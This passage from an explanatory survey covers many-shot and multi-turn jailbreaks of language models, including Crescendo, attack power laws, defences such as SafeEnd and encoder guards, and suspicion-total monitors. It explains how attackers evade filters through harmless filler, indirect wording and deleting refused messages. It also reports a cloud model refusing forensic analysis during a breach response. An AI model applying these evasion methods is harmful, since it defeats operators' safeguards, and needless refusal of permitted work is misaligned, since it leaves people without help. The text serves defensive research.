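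Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family were also more vulnerable, generally needing fewer examples to reach the same probability of a harmful reply. Anthropic's explanation is that larger models tend to be better at in-context learning. Performance on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning followed the same kind of curve as the attack, which supports this explanation. Developers may therefore find the attack hard to prevent, because weakening in-context learning could also make the model worse at learning from the teacher's ten comments.

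The basic attack needs direct access to the model through a programming interface, because consumer chat services did not let users insert an invented conversation history. But a user can also write the exchanges as ordinary text with different speaker labels. Anil and colleagues tried swapped, translated and question-and-answer labels, and all three seemed to make the attack somewhat more effective. A filter that searches for the standard labels would therefore do little to stop the attack.

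### The power law

Success rates are uninformative when nearly every attempt fails, so Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful reply. They found that

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C · n^(−α) + K.

P is the probability of the harmful reply after n examples, and E is the average over the requests in the test. Because of the minus sign, the left side falls towards zero as the harmful reply becomes more likely. C sets the height of the curve, and therefore how well the model resists with few examples. The exponent α sets how quickly resistance falls as examples are added. K is a floor that remains however many examples the attacker uses.

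If an attack needs the left side to fall to some level L, the formula gives the number of examples as

n = (C / (L − K))^(1/α).

If K = 0, α = 0.5 and L = 1 (a probability of about 37%), the attacker needs C² examples. When C is 16, that is 256 examples. If a developer doubles C to 32, the attacker needs 1,024, four times as many. If the attacker then combines the examples with another jailbreak that halves C, the number falls back to 256.

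This example uses values that make the arithmetic easy, and α varies between tasks and models. Multiplying C by m multiplies the number of examples the attack needs by m^(1/α), so the same increase in C delays the attack more when α is small. The probability in the formula is for one exact reply. A model may be very likely to write some version of the essay but unlikely to use any particular wording, so the curve does not directly give the attack's success rate.

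A higher C can still stop the attack if the examples it needs no longer fit in the prompt. If the school's assistant has room for at most 500 examples, an attack that needs 1,024 fails. But this protection depends on the length limit, so a later version with a longer window could be vulnerable again. Reducing α gives more lasting protection. With C at 16, halving α from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the requirement from 256 examples to 65,536, and at α = 0 further examples have no effect. Raising K to L or above would also stop the attack at any length.

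Combining attacks reduced the prompt length required. Adding to each example a jailbreak based on competing objectives, of the kind Wei and colleagues described, made harmful replies more likely at every length tested. Adding a GCG suffix helped greatly when there were no examples but much less when there were many, possibly because the suffix worked only at certain positions in the prompt.

### Training a model to resist

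General safety training raised C but did not reduce α. Anil and colleagues then trained models specifically on many-shot attacks. They fine-tuned one model on harmless replies to attacks with up to ten examples and tested it with up to 30. In another experiment, they used reinforcement learning to penalise harmful replies to similar prompts. Anthropic wrote that such training "merely delayed the jailbreak". Both methods made a harmful reply less likely when there were no examples, but neither did much to slow the rise in that likelihood as examples were added.

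Ackerman and Panickssery got a better result a year later with Llama 3.1 8B. Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 study. They combined fine-tuning with input sanitization, which removes the special markers that separate a user's turns from the assistant's, so the attacker has to invent other labels. About 4,000 training examples taught the model to give a proper reply after a run of bad ones, under both real and invented labels. The training set also included ordinary conversations and number puzzles, to preserve the model's other abilities.

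On three of their four test sets, adding examples no longer made the fine-tuned model more likely to give the harmful reply. On the fourth, the likelihood still rose, but more slowly. With 48 examples and the usual markers, the share of replies that one of the two judge models rated appropriate rose from 56% to 98% on one set of harmful questions and from 4% to 100% on the insult test. Sanitization without fine-tuning reached 99% on the harmful questions but only 27% on the insult test.

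Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded because their training examples included invented labels. The length of the training attacks may also have mattered. Anil's team trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks about as long as the longest ones they tested. They estimate that on the hardest test set, the attack would begin to work against the fine-tuned model at around 256 examples. They give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, which is too short for that test, although other researchers have run Llama 3.1 models with 128,000. So it is still unclear whether their training changes the curve at the lengths that matter most.

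Fine-tuning had small side effects. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and did equally well on a task that it could learn only from examples. In ordinary conversations, however, two judges preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20% of the time.

### Harmless examples and filler

Many-shot attacks can work without harmful examples. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and 50 harmful requests that the models normally refused. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and on Llama models they often worked better. Repeating one exchange also worked, as did meaningless dummy text. These results suggest that the attack doesn't depend on the model learning to comply from harmful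 examples.

The prompt's total length mattered more than the number of examples. Prompts of the same length had similar success rates whether they contained a few long examples or many short ones. Varied topics gave no consistent advantage over a single topic, contrary to the 2024 result. Kim and colleagues suggest the results differ because they used public collections of harmful questions, while Anil's team generated new ones.

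In most of the experiments, a separate jailbreak instruction came before the filler. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. The success rate peaked at a few hundred to a thousand tokens, fell, then rose again near the limit. The smooth power law describes the probability of a given reply, not the success rate, but this pattern is a reason not to assume that a longer attack always does better.

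Length alone cannot be the explanation, because in the 2024 study a long run of examples about discrimination failed where a varied run succeeded. The model may follow the examples, and its safety training may separately become less reliable in long prompts. A comparison on Llama 3.1 8B fits this idea. Before the developers trained the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, harmful examples worked better than harmless ones. After training, harmless examples worked better, as if the model had learned to resist harmful examples but not long prompts in general.

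Filters have more trouble detecting a harmful request hidden in harmless filler than a prompt full of harmful examples. A many-shot prompt full of invented cheating gives a guard hundreds of chances to detect a violation. If the pupil instead fills the prompt with ordinary questions about photosynthesis, only the last sentence, a tiny part of the text, breaks the rules. *LongGuard* included attacks of this second kind. Checking in segments raised the six guards' average recall on these attacks from 65% to 81%, well below the 100% they reached on many-shot prompts.

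### Warnings and refusals added to the prompt

An operator can also add text to a long prompt before the model answers it. Anil and colleagues tested two such additions against an attack with 205 examples, which succeeded 61% of the time on requests for help with deception. A warning about jailbreaks, placed before and after the user's text, reduced the success rate to 2%, while examples of refusals, placed before the user's text, reduced it only to 54%. They left the warning's effect on ordinary use to future work.

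Two years later, *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that one refusal can be enough if it comes last. The paper's defence, SafeEnd, adds the same short example of a harmful question and a refusal to every prompt, after the user's request. At the school, the example could be a pupil asking for a finished coursework essay and the assistant declining. On Llama 3.1 8B, most of the effect came from where the example was placed.

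| Where the refusal example stands | Many-shot success, HarmBench | Many-shot success, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Before the attack | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| In the middle of the attack | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the final request | 4.2% | 4.5% |

HarmBench and AdvBench are public collections of harmful requests. The table suggests that the refusals in the 2024 study did so little because they came at the beginning of the prompt, with 205 examples between them and the request. The warning appeared at both the beginning and the end, but it was also worded differently, so the 2024 results alone are not enough to separate the effect of its position from that of its wording.

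Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested a variant of the many-shot attack and two attacks that run over several messages. They report that the average success rate against Llama 3.1 8B, over all four attacks and both collections, fell from 76.7% to 2.8%. The eight individual results actually average 2.3%, but the difference does not affect the conclusion. A larger inconsistency concerns the number of examples used against Qwen2.5 7B. The main results give a success rate of 39.5% with 32 examples, but a later passage gives 22.0% for 32 examples and 39.5% for the longest attacks.

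SafeEnd had little effect on harmless use. Scores on tests of mathematics, science and long documents fell by less than one percentage point. In one test, Llama refused 9.2% of harmless prompts with the defence and 9.0% without it. In another, Qwen's refusal rate doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%, which is still low.

The results do not cover an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. One of the multi-turn attacks adjusts its messages to the model's replies, but it was designed before SafeEnd existed. The paper lists tests against "more adaptive adversaries" as future work. These tests matter because the added example is short, public and identical for every user, so an attacker can rehearse against a copy. The success rate was also exactly zero in all 16 comparisons involving multi-turn attacks, including one on GPT-4o where it had been 100%. A result this clean needs independent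 replication before an operator relies on it.

### Drift in internal representations

Chen, Zhang and colleagues explain the attack by what happens inside the model. A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which reflects the token's meaning in context. They plotted the representations of ordinary harmful and harmless prompts along the two directions in which these varied most. The harmful and harmless prompts formed separate groups.

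They then plotted one harmful request after different numbers of examples. With one example, the request lay among the harmful prompts. With 2, 4 and 8, it moved steadily towards the harmless ones, and with 16 it lay fully among them. The same happened in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. If refusal depends on a request being represented as harmful, this drift would explain why the model stops refusing. The model would represent the pupil's request less and less as cheating, even though its wording stays the same.

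The paper goes further and argues that the examples act like temporary fine-tuning on harmful data. Its approximation for the shift in the representation of a request x is

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) · Σ ∇Z(x) · ∇Lᵢ,

where the sum runs over the N examples. Lᵢ measures how poorly the model predicts the answer in example i, and ∇Lᵢ is the way that error changes with the model's weights. ∇Z(x) is the corresponding change in the representation, and η is the size of the training step. In words, the request moves roughly as it would if somebody had trained the model briefly on the examples.

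This argument has two problems. The derivation defines the shifted representation as the one a training step would produce, so it assumes the equivalence it is meant to prove. The formula also divides by N, which makes the shift an average over the examples. Unless η grows with N, 200 similar examples should move the request no further than 20 would, yet the theory is supposed to explain why longer attacks are stronger.

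The paper's explanation of the defence also has a problem. Models such as Llama process text from left to right, so text placed after a request can change only the state from which the model begins its reply, not the representation of the request. The added refusal therefore cannot pull the request back towards the harmful group, contrary to the paper's description. SafeEnd may work simply because a refusal is the most recent example in the prompt. The measured drift is still useful evidence about the attack, and it does not depend on the fine-tuning theory.

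### Results on newer models

Many-shot attacks had become much less effective against some models by 2025. In tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, attacks with 256 examples succeeded 10.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 when no defence was added. Adding SafeEnd kept both rates at or below 2.5%.

A more recent comparison shows that this improvement is not general. *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, November 2026) used a 256-example attack as a baseline for its own method. The comparison used 50 requests from AdvBench, which two different judges scored, and 80 from HarmBench.

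| Model | AdvBench, GPT-4 as judge | AdvBench, Llama Guard as judge | HarmBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0% | 10% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54% | 50% | 36% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 68% | 71% | 68.5% |

The average gives the two collections equal weight. The judges broadly agree, so the scoring did not create the gap between the first three models and the last two. Anthropic had announced measures against many-shot attacks in April 2024, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the following year, was the most vulnerable of the five. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released newer models by the time the comparison appeared, and these figures may not apply to them.

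The two studies used different setups, so their results do not show that Google's models became worse between versions 2.5 and 3.1 while DeepSeek's improved. The later study may have allowed more than one try, since its token accounts list three model calls for each many-shot attack on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. He and Li reached the models through online services and observed only the replies, so a rate of zero could mean that the model resisted the examples or that a filter in front of it blocked the prompt.

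## Harm built up over a conversation

A multi-turn attack uses a real conversation with the model, rather than the fabricated one in a many-shot prompt. The model's own earlier replies make each new request seem reasonable.

Suppose a pupil tells the school's assistant that a piece for Mr Hall is due on Friday, and asks what caused the First World War. The assistant explains four causes. The pupil asks which one historians argue about most, then asks for a sample paragraph on it, then for paragraphs on the other three. The pupil's fifth message is "Join them up and add an opening and an ending." The reply is a finished essay, although the pupil never asked for one.

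The table shows what three filters would receive when the fifth message arrives.

| Filter | Input | What the filter can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Last message only | "Join them up and add an opening and an ending" | The pupil wants some pieces of text combined |
| User's messages only | All five messages | The subject and the deadline, but not whether the assistant wrote the paragraphs or refused |
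| Full transcript | Five messages and four replies | The assistant has written four paragraphs, and its next reply will turn them into an essay |

Better training would not help a filter that reads only the last message, because a pupil who had written the paragraphs unaided could send the same message. Reading all of the user's messages helps if the user reveals the goal along the way, but a careful attacker can leave the revealing details to the assistant's replies. The full transcript contains the whole violation, which it would not if the task were spread over several accounts, but a filter that reads the transcript still has to recognise the violation.

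### Crescendo

The best-known attack of this kind is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan of Microsoft describe in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). The attacker starts with a harmless question, then refers back to the model's own replies while moving towards a forbidden one. Most of the messages lack the recognisable malicious text that, the researchers note, lets input filters block many older jailbreaks once they are published.

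A small experiment on Llama 2 shows how much indirect wording matters. Researchers used three messages to lead the model toward writing a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated compliance from the first word of the reply, since the model usually began refusals with "I" and acceptances with "Sure". The estimate was 99.9% when the last message referred to the swear word only as "it", but fell to 17.3% without the first message. When the last message named the word, the estimate was below 1%, even with the earlier messages in place. In this example, the model refused the direct wording that a filter would have caught most easily.

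Russinovich and colleagues then automated the attack, using GPT-4 to read each reply and write the next message. If the target refused, the program deleted the refused message and tried another, up to ten times. They tested 50 harmful requests, with ten runs per request and up to ten rounds per run. The table compares Crescendo with three other attacks that also had ten runs. Of these, PAIR repeatedly rewrites a single prompt, and the Contextual Interaction Attack asks a series of preparatory questions.

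| Attack | GPT-4, average run | GPT-4, at least one run in ten | Gemini Pro, average run | Gemini Pro, at least one run in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |

Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4 was 16 to 34 percentage points higher than those of the other attacks. The paper's abstract gives the advantage as 29% to 61%, which is the difference as a share of Crescendo's own success rate. The many-shot attack was probably weaker than it could have been, because the researchers had to limit it to 100 examples from a public collection.

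If a user edits a refused message and sends it again, the transcript contains only the version that worked. A filter that reads only the current transcript therefore cannot detect the earlier refusals. To use them as evidence, the service has to keep its own log of edited and deleted messages.

### Human attackers

A few months later, the data company Scale AI asked experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 through an ordinary chat window. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, which used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Up to three people tried each request separately, for at most 30 minutes each. Human reviewers and then GPT-4o checked the successes.

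On the three defences with public weights, human testers had a success rate 20 to 65 percentage points higher than six automated attacks combined, counting a success by any of the six. Against the fourth, a closed system called CYGNET, the testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests. CYGNET's developers had reported 0% for the automated attacks they tried. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and about 92% of them used more than one message.

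In the study, low success rates for automated single-message attacks did not predict safety against human attackers. The study does not isolate the effect of conversation, because the testers differed from the programs in other ways. They were skilled, could adapt to each reply, and could send any number of messages within their half hour. Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison. They also left out guard models and perplexity filters, so the attacks only had to overcome the model's own training.

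### Cisco's tests of 15 models

More recent figures come from Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from five companies. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and an average of 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table gives success rates for seven of the models.

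| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

In the single-turn column, GPT-5.4 is almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 and far safer than Nova 2 Lite, but it is the worst of the three in the multi-turn column. A buyer who looked only at the single-turn results would therefore overestimate its safety. Newer models have since replaced several of these, so the rates themselves may be out of date.

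The Nova results also show a problem with the comparison. The success rate on all three Nova models fell by 26 to 35 percentage points when attackers could send several messages. Extra messages alone should not make an attack less successful, because the attacker can always stop after the first. The two tests must have differed in something else, probably the requests themselves or the way the attacks opened. That difference could also have enlarged the increases on other models.

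Crescendo, which escalates gradually, succeeded in 20% of attacks across all 15 models, the lowest rate of the five multi-turn strategies that Conley and Chang compare. Role-play had the highest rate, at 30%. Many of the multi-turn successes therefore probably involved messages that a filter could have flagged without the rest of the conversation. The tests don't show how many a filter would have caught, because Cisco tested the models without content filters.

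### How much comes from extra tries

A conversation gives the attacker more context and more chances. Every message after a refusal is another try, and so is every new conversation. These extra tries might explain some or even most of the advantage that multi-turn attacks have over single-turn ones.

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% for an automated attack that could use five turns, compared with 35% for single-turn attempts. If each single-turn attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five would be

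1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 88%.

Extra tries could therefore explain the whole gap. But this calculation gives an upper bound on their effect, because it assumes every request is equally hard. If the model always answered 35% of the requests and never answered the rest, five tries would still succeed on only 35%, and the gain to 86% would have to come from the conversation.

*MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one single-turn attempt and one multi-turn attempt at each harmful aim, and the multi-turn attempts succeeded more often. Repeated attempts cannot explain that difference, but a weak single-turn attack could. One program wrote all the single-turn prompts, and a better program might have narrowed the gap. The multi-turn attempts were also longer, since each included several replies from the model.

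In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how much five multi-turn attacks depend on their budgets. They ran each attack on 159 requests, first with its developers' settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target, then with at most ten exchanges and no restarts.

| Attack | GPT-4o, up to 50 exchanges | GPT-4o, up to 10 | GPT-5, up to 50 exchanges | GPT-5, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
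| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 35.2% | 15.1% |

The success rates of the last three attacks fell by 12 to 35 percentage points on these models. These attacks restart with a new plan or go back to an earlier point, so extra tries accounted for much of their success. The rates for Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door, which both escalate gradually, hardly changed. But each attack's own judge scored these results, and some judges were stricter than others. When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate on GPT-4o with the larger budget fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, while Crescendo's fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%.

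These results suggest that Crescendo does not need many restarts. They do not show that ten messages in one conversation work better than ten separate prompts, because Zhang and colleagues compared multi-turn attacks only with one another. The most informative test would give single-turn and multi-turn attackers the same requests, number of model replies and judge.

Which defence is worth building depends on whether an attack works because of extra tries or because of the context that builds up over the conversation. If it needs extra tries, the service can slow it down by limiting retries or treating repeated refusals as a warning. These measures will do little if the built-up context lets an attacker succeed on the first attempt.

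### What the model registers as harmful

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) suggests why the context matters by examining the internal activity of Llama 3 8B and a version hardened with a method called circuit breakers. The method changes how the model represents harmful text so that it cannot easily continue writing it. Its developers had used it to cut the success rate of various single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54% of the time on the hardened model, compared with 64% on the original.

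The researchers then examined five successful conversations. They trained a probe on the model's internal activity to tell harmful replies from harmless ones. The probe was more than 99% accurate on single exchanges that were not in its training data. The researchers applied it to the final, harmful reply in each conversation, keeping that reply the same while varying the number of exchanges before it.

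Adding earlier exchanges usually made the probe classify less of the reply as harmful, and the first exchange added often caused the sharpest fall. Replacing the conversation with a direct request for the same content made the probe classify much more of the reply as harmful. At the school, the model might represent the same essay as forbidden text after "Write my graded history essay" and as ordinary help after four paragraphs of discussion.

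The researchers also put the whole conversation, including the model's earlier replies, into a single user message. The probe's results were nearly identical, and the attack still generally worked. The model therefore did not seem to treat its earlier replies differently from the same words written by the user. Hiding those replies from the model made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations but had little effect in others, where the user's messages probably had more influence.

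Five conversations and two closely related models are a small sample, and the researchers chose attacks that had succeeded. The probe was trained on single exchanges, so it may also have reacted to a long history unlike its training data rather than to harm, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. Putting an unrelated conversation of the same length before the same reply would help to test this.

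Either explanation is a problem for a filter trained only on single exchanges. In this experiment, the probe classified the whole conversation, and the extra context made it less accurate. Giving such a filter the full transcript may not be enough unless it is also trained on harmful conversations that develop slowly.

### Adding up suspicion

A monitor can also score each message and keep a running total. The audit by Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that uses the rule

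Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + lᵢ), with G₀ = 0.

Gᵢ is the total after message i. The increment lᵢ is the logarithm of the ratio between how often that message's score appears in attacks and how often it appears in harmless conversations. A score three times as common in attacks adds about 1.1, an equally common score adds nothing, and a score half as common subtracts about 0.7. The monitor stops the conversation when the total reaches a threshold h. The total cannot fall below zero, so a pupil cannot offset later harmful questions by asking 20 innocent ones first.

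Suppose h is 3 and there are two pupils. One asks about the Friday deadline, then asks whether teachers can detect AI writing, then asks for the graded essay. The other is the pupil from the start of this section. The increments are invented for illustration.

| Message | Loud attack, lᵢ | Total | Quiet attack, lᵢ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
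| 3 | 2.0 | 3.5, stopped | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | | | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | | | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The loud attack crosses the threshold at the third message. The total for the quiet attack stays well below the threshold throughout, and it drops at the message that produces the essay, because "Join them up" looks harmless when scored on its own.

For a given rate of false alarms, the rule is guaranteed to keep the worst-case delay before detection close to the minimum, provided the increments average below zero in harmless conversations and above zero once an attack has begun. In the quiet attack they average slightly below zero, so the guarantee does not apply. If they averaged 0.1 instead, the monitor would stop the conversation, but only after about 30 messages.

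### The audit's multi-turn results

Pratap and colleagues ran 6,000 attack conversations, 1,000 on each of six models. Each attack split a goal over four messages, and 2,526 of the conversations ended in a jailbreak. The monitor flagged 306 of those, a recall of 12.11%. It also flagged 523 of the other 3,474 conversations, a false positive rate of 15.1%. The monitor was therefore slightly more likely to flag a conversation that did not end in a jailbreak than one that did.

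| Model | Conversations that ended in a jailbreak | Conversations with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.7% | 12.7% |
| Granite 4.1 | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Phi-4 | 56.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 34.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 5.0% | 0.6% |

The four models that had refused every single-message attack without a defence all gave way in some conversations, though OLMo did so rarely.

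The audit counts a conversation as clean if it did not end in a jailbreak, but the conversations were attacks, so the 15.1% is not a false positive rate in the usual sense. Many of the 523 alarms may have correctly flagged an attack that the model refused. Those alarms would add no protection, but they would not interrupt honest users. Measuring how often the monitor interrupts ordinary pupils would require running it on ordinary conversations.

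According to Pratap and colleagues, the paper that introduced this kind of monitor reported a defence success rate of 93%. A defence success rate can include attacks that fail because the model refuses, whereas the 12.11% here is recall, which covers only attacks that worked. The closer comparison is probably the 63% of conversations in the audit that ended either without a jailbreak or with an alarm, which is still far below 93%.

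Pratap and colleagues attribute the gap to the attacks because individual messages in the original benchmark were more suspicious than their own, which were polite and ordinary. This explanation is plausible and matches the quiet attack in the example.

The auditors' choice of scoring rule is another possible explanation. The original monitor reread the conversation so far after each message and decided whether to stop it. Its paper did not specify how to add up evidence across messages, so the auditors supplied a running total. They chose it for its guarantee and describe it as the most favourable option, but it may have made the monitor worse. A judge that reads "Join them up" together with the earlier messages can recognise an essay in progress. If the scorer judged each message separately, as the audit's formula suggests, the monitor had only five unremarkable scores to add up.

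A keyword list scored half of the 6,000 conversations and a language model scored the other half, but the audit reports only the combined result. A keyword list cannot detect a goal that the user never names, so it may have pulled the average down. Pratap and colleagues say that reporting separate figures for the two scorers is the most important follow-up for this part of their work.

The gap could come from the attacks, the running total or the keyword list. Running the original monitor on the audit's conversations, and the audit's version on the original benchmark, would separate these explanations. Until someone runs these tests, the 12.11% figure is evidence against adding up weak scores from individual messages, and much weaker evidence against monitors that judge the conversation as a whole.

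### Small classifiers and larger judges

Operators do not have a large model judge every conversation, partly because of the cost. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC (June 2026) tested whether much smaller classifiers could do the job. They used encoders, which read a whole text at once and output a label instead of generating words. They trained two, with 150 million and 400 million parameters, on labels decided by a majority vote of seven larger judges.

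The test used 42,899 replies that four recent models gave to single-message and multi-turn attacks. In the decomposition attacks, the target answered four harmless-looking questions, then received a request to combine its answers. In the escalation attacks, the requests gradually became more sensitive. Another model planned each attack in advance, so the attacks could not adapt to the target's replies. The encoders received only the final question and answer.

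| Judge | Missed, single-message | Missed, escalation | Missed, decomposition | Share of all flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 150 million parameters | 30.5% | 33.2% | 50.6% | 51.9% |
| Encoder, 400 million parameters | 13.2% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 30.4% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion parameters | 61.8% | 74.8% | 67.1% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini with SorryBench instructions | 9.3% | 9.0% | 14.8% | 58.5% |
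| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

The smaller encoder missed half of the harmful decomposition cases, which Jeon and colleagues attribute to the missing context. But the larger encoder received the same input and missed only 11.6%. This was possible because the final step of each attack required the target to combine its earlier answers, so the last reply could contain the whole harmful result. The larger encoder would lose this advantage if the pupil joined the paragraphs outside the system.

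The larger encoder's low miss rate came with many more false alarms. It flagged 13.4% of all replies, compared with 4.8% for the smaller one. Calculated from the published figures, the share of harmless replies wrongly flagged was about 10% for the larger encoder and 2.4% for the smaller. The smaller encoder was slightly better on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. It scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one 93.9% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the larger encoder. Much of the apparent benefit of size may therefore come from flagging more replies. Claude Haiku is a more extreme case, since it missed almost nothing but was wrong about four of every five replies it flagged.

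The labels make all of these rates uncertain. According to the paper, they describe the original prompts, not the replies. If so, a judge that correctly passed a refusal to a harmful prompt would count as having missed harm. The results also imply that only about 5% of the examples were labeled harmful, which seems low for material from two collections designed to test safety. Decomposition was hard to assess even for the seven judges used to create the training labels. Their agreement on those cases was 0.095, the lowest for any type of attack, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

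The difference in speed is much clearer. On the same machine, the smaller encoder checked 245 exchanges per second and Llama Guard 4 checked 1.3, with typical delays of about 4 and 718 milliseconds. An operator could run such an encoder on the whole conversation after every message, but would first need to train it on whole conversations.

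## Why filters pass their tests and fail in use

Developers can build more thorough filters than most services run. The choice of filter depends on how long users will wait, how much computing power the operator will pay for, and how many harmless requests the filter may block.

### Speed and cost

Users notice when a filter delays every reply, so *Persona Guardrail* sets a target of 100 milliseconds per check. On one accelerator, with inputs capped at 4,096 tokens, at least 90% of checks met the target at every load tested, but the slowest 1% missed it once traffic reached 30 requests per second. Longer inputs take longer to check, so a speed target limits how much text a filter can read. It also rules out reasoning as slow as DeepSeek-R1's, which took 3.49 seconds per prompt in tests by Fairoze and colleagues.

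An operator also pays to check every message, although nearly all of them are harmless. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) expect most services to use guards smaller than the main model for this reason. The filters in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the computing cost of the model they protected, even though the company built them on a smaller Claude model to save money. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cut the extra computation to 3.5% of what the previous generation needed, using a check that needs very little computation on every exchange and a larger classifier as the second stage.

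A small guard can perform as well as a larger one. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) kept only 18 of a language model's 32 layers and trained those layers to score text for harm. On the company's own test, their guard matched or beat models that used 2 to 14 times as much computation per item. But a guard chosen for speed has less capacity to decode a cipher or follow a long story, and an ordinary test may contain few ciphers or long stories.

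### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, results that would look good in most published tests.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 5,000 |

Of about 5,090 flags, only 90 are right, or 1.8%. In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

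precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Better recall hardly helps, because even if a filter caught all 100 harmful requests, about 98% of its flags would still be false positives. For half the flags to be right at 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to 0.009%, or about one in 11,000 harmless requests.

The same filter would be far more precise at a school where 10% of requests were for graded essays. It would make 90,000 correct flags and 4,500 false ones per million requests, a precision of 95%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes this point about defences against deception, and notes that a common measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless cases does not change with the base rate, so an operator cannot tell from a high score how many flags will be false.

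False alarms can do damage. According to Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, a cloud model delayed the AI company Hugging Face's response to a breach in July 2026 by refusing to analyse forensic data. False alarms also take up time if people review the flags. At one minute each, 5,090 flags would take about 85 hours.

Raising a guard's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful requests through, and how many more depends on the guard. Ovalle and colleagues set each guard's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless requests. Their own guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests, and the next best caught 66.1%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught only 46.6%, although it had nearly matched the top guard on a score that combines recall and precision. Its scores clustered near 0 and 1, so its threshold could not be adjusted much without losing many correct flags. Even a 5% limit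 would allow 50,000 false alarms on the million requests in the example.

Retraining does not necessarily remove the trade-off. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports retraining a compact guard with six rounds of added data and one change of training objective. Repeatedly, the guard either blocked more disguised harmful requests along with more disguised harmless ones, or blocked fewer of both. Precision alone is also a poor target, because a guard can achieve it by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content (*TRACE*, 2026).

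Operators have another reason to loosen a filter because they hear about false alarms more often than misses. A pupil whose algebra question gets blocked will complain, while a pupil who gets a finished essay has good reason to keep quiet. The filter's own statistics do not correct this bias. *Persona Guardrail* warns that block rates do not estimate error rates unless somebody labels a sample of the requests. With 100 harmful requests per million, a random sample of 10,000 would contain one harmful request on average, so measuring recall this way would require labelling a very large number of requests.

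### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

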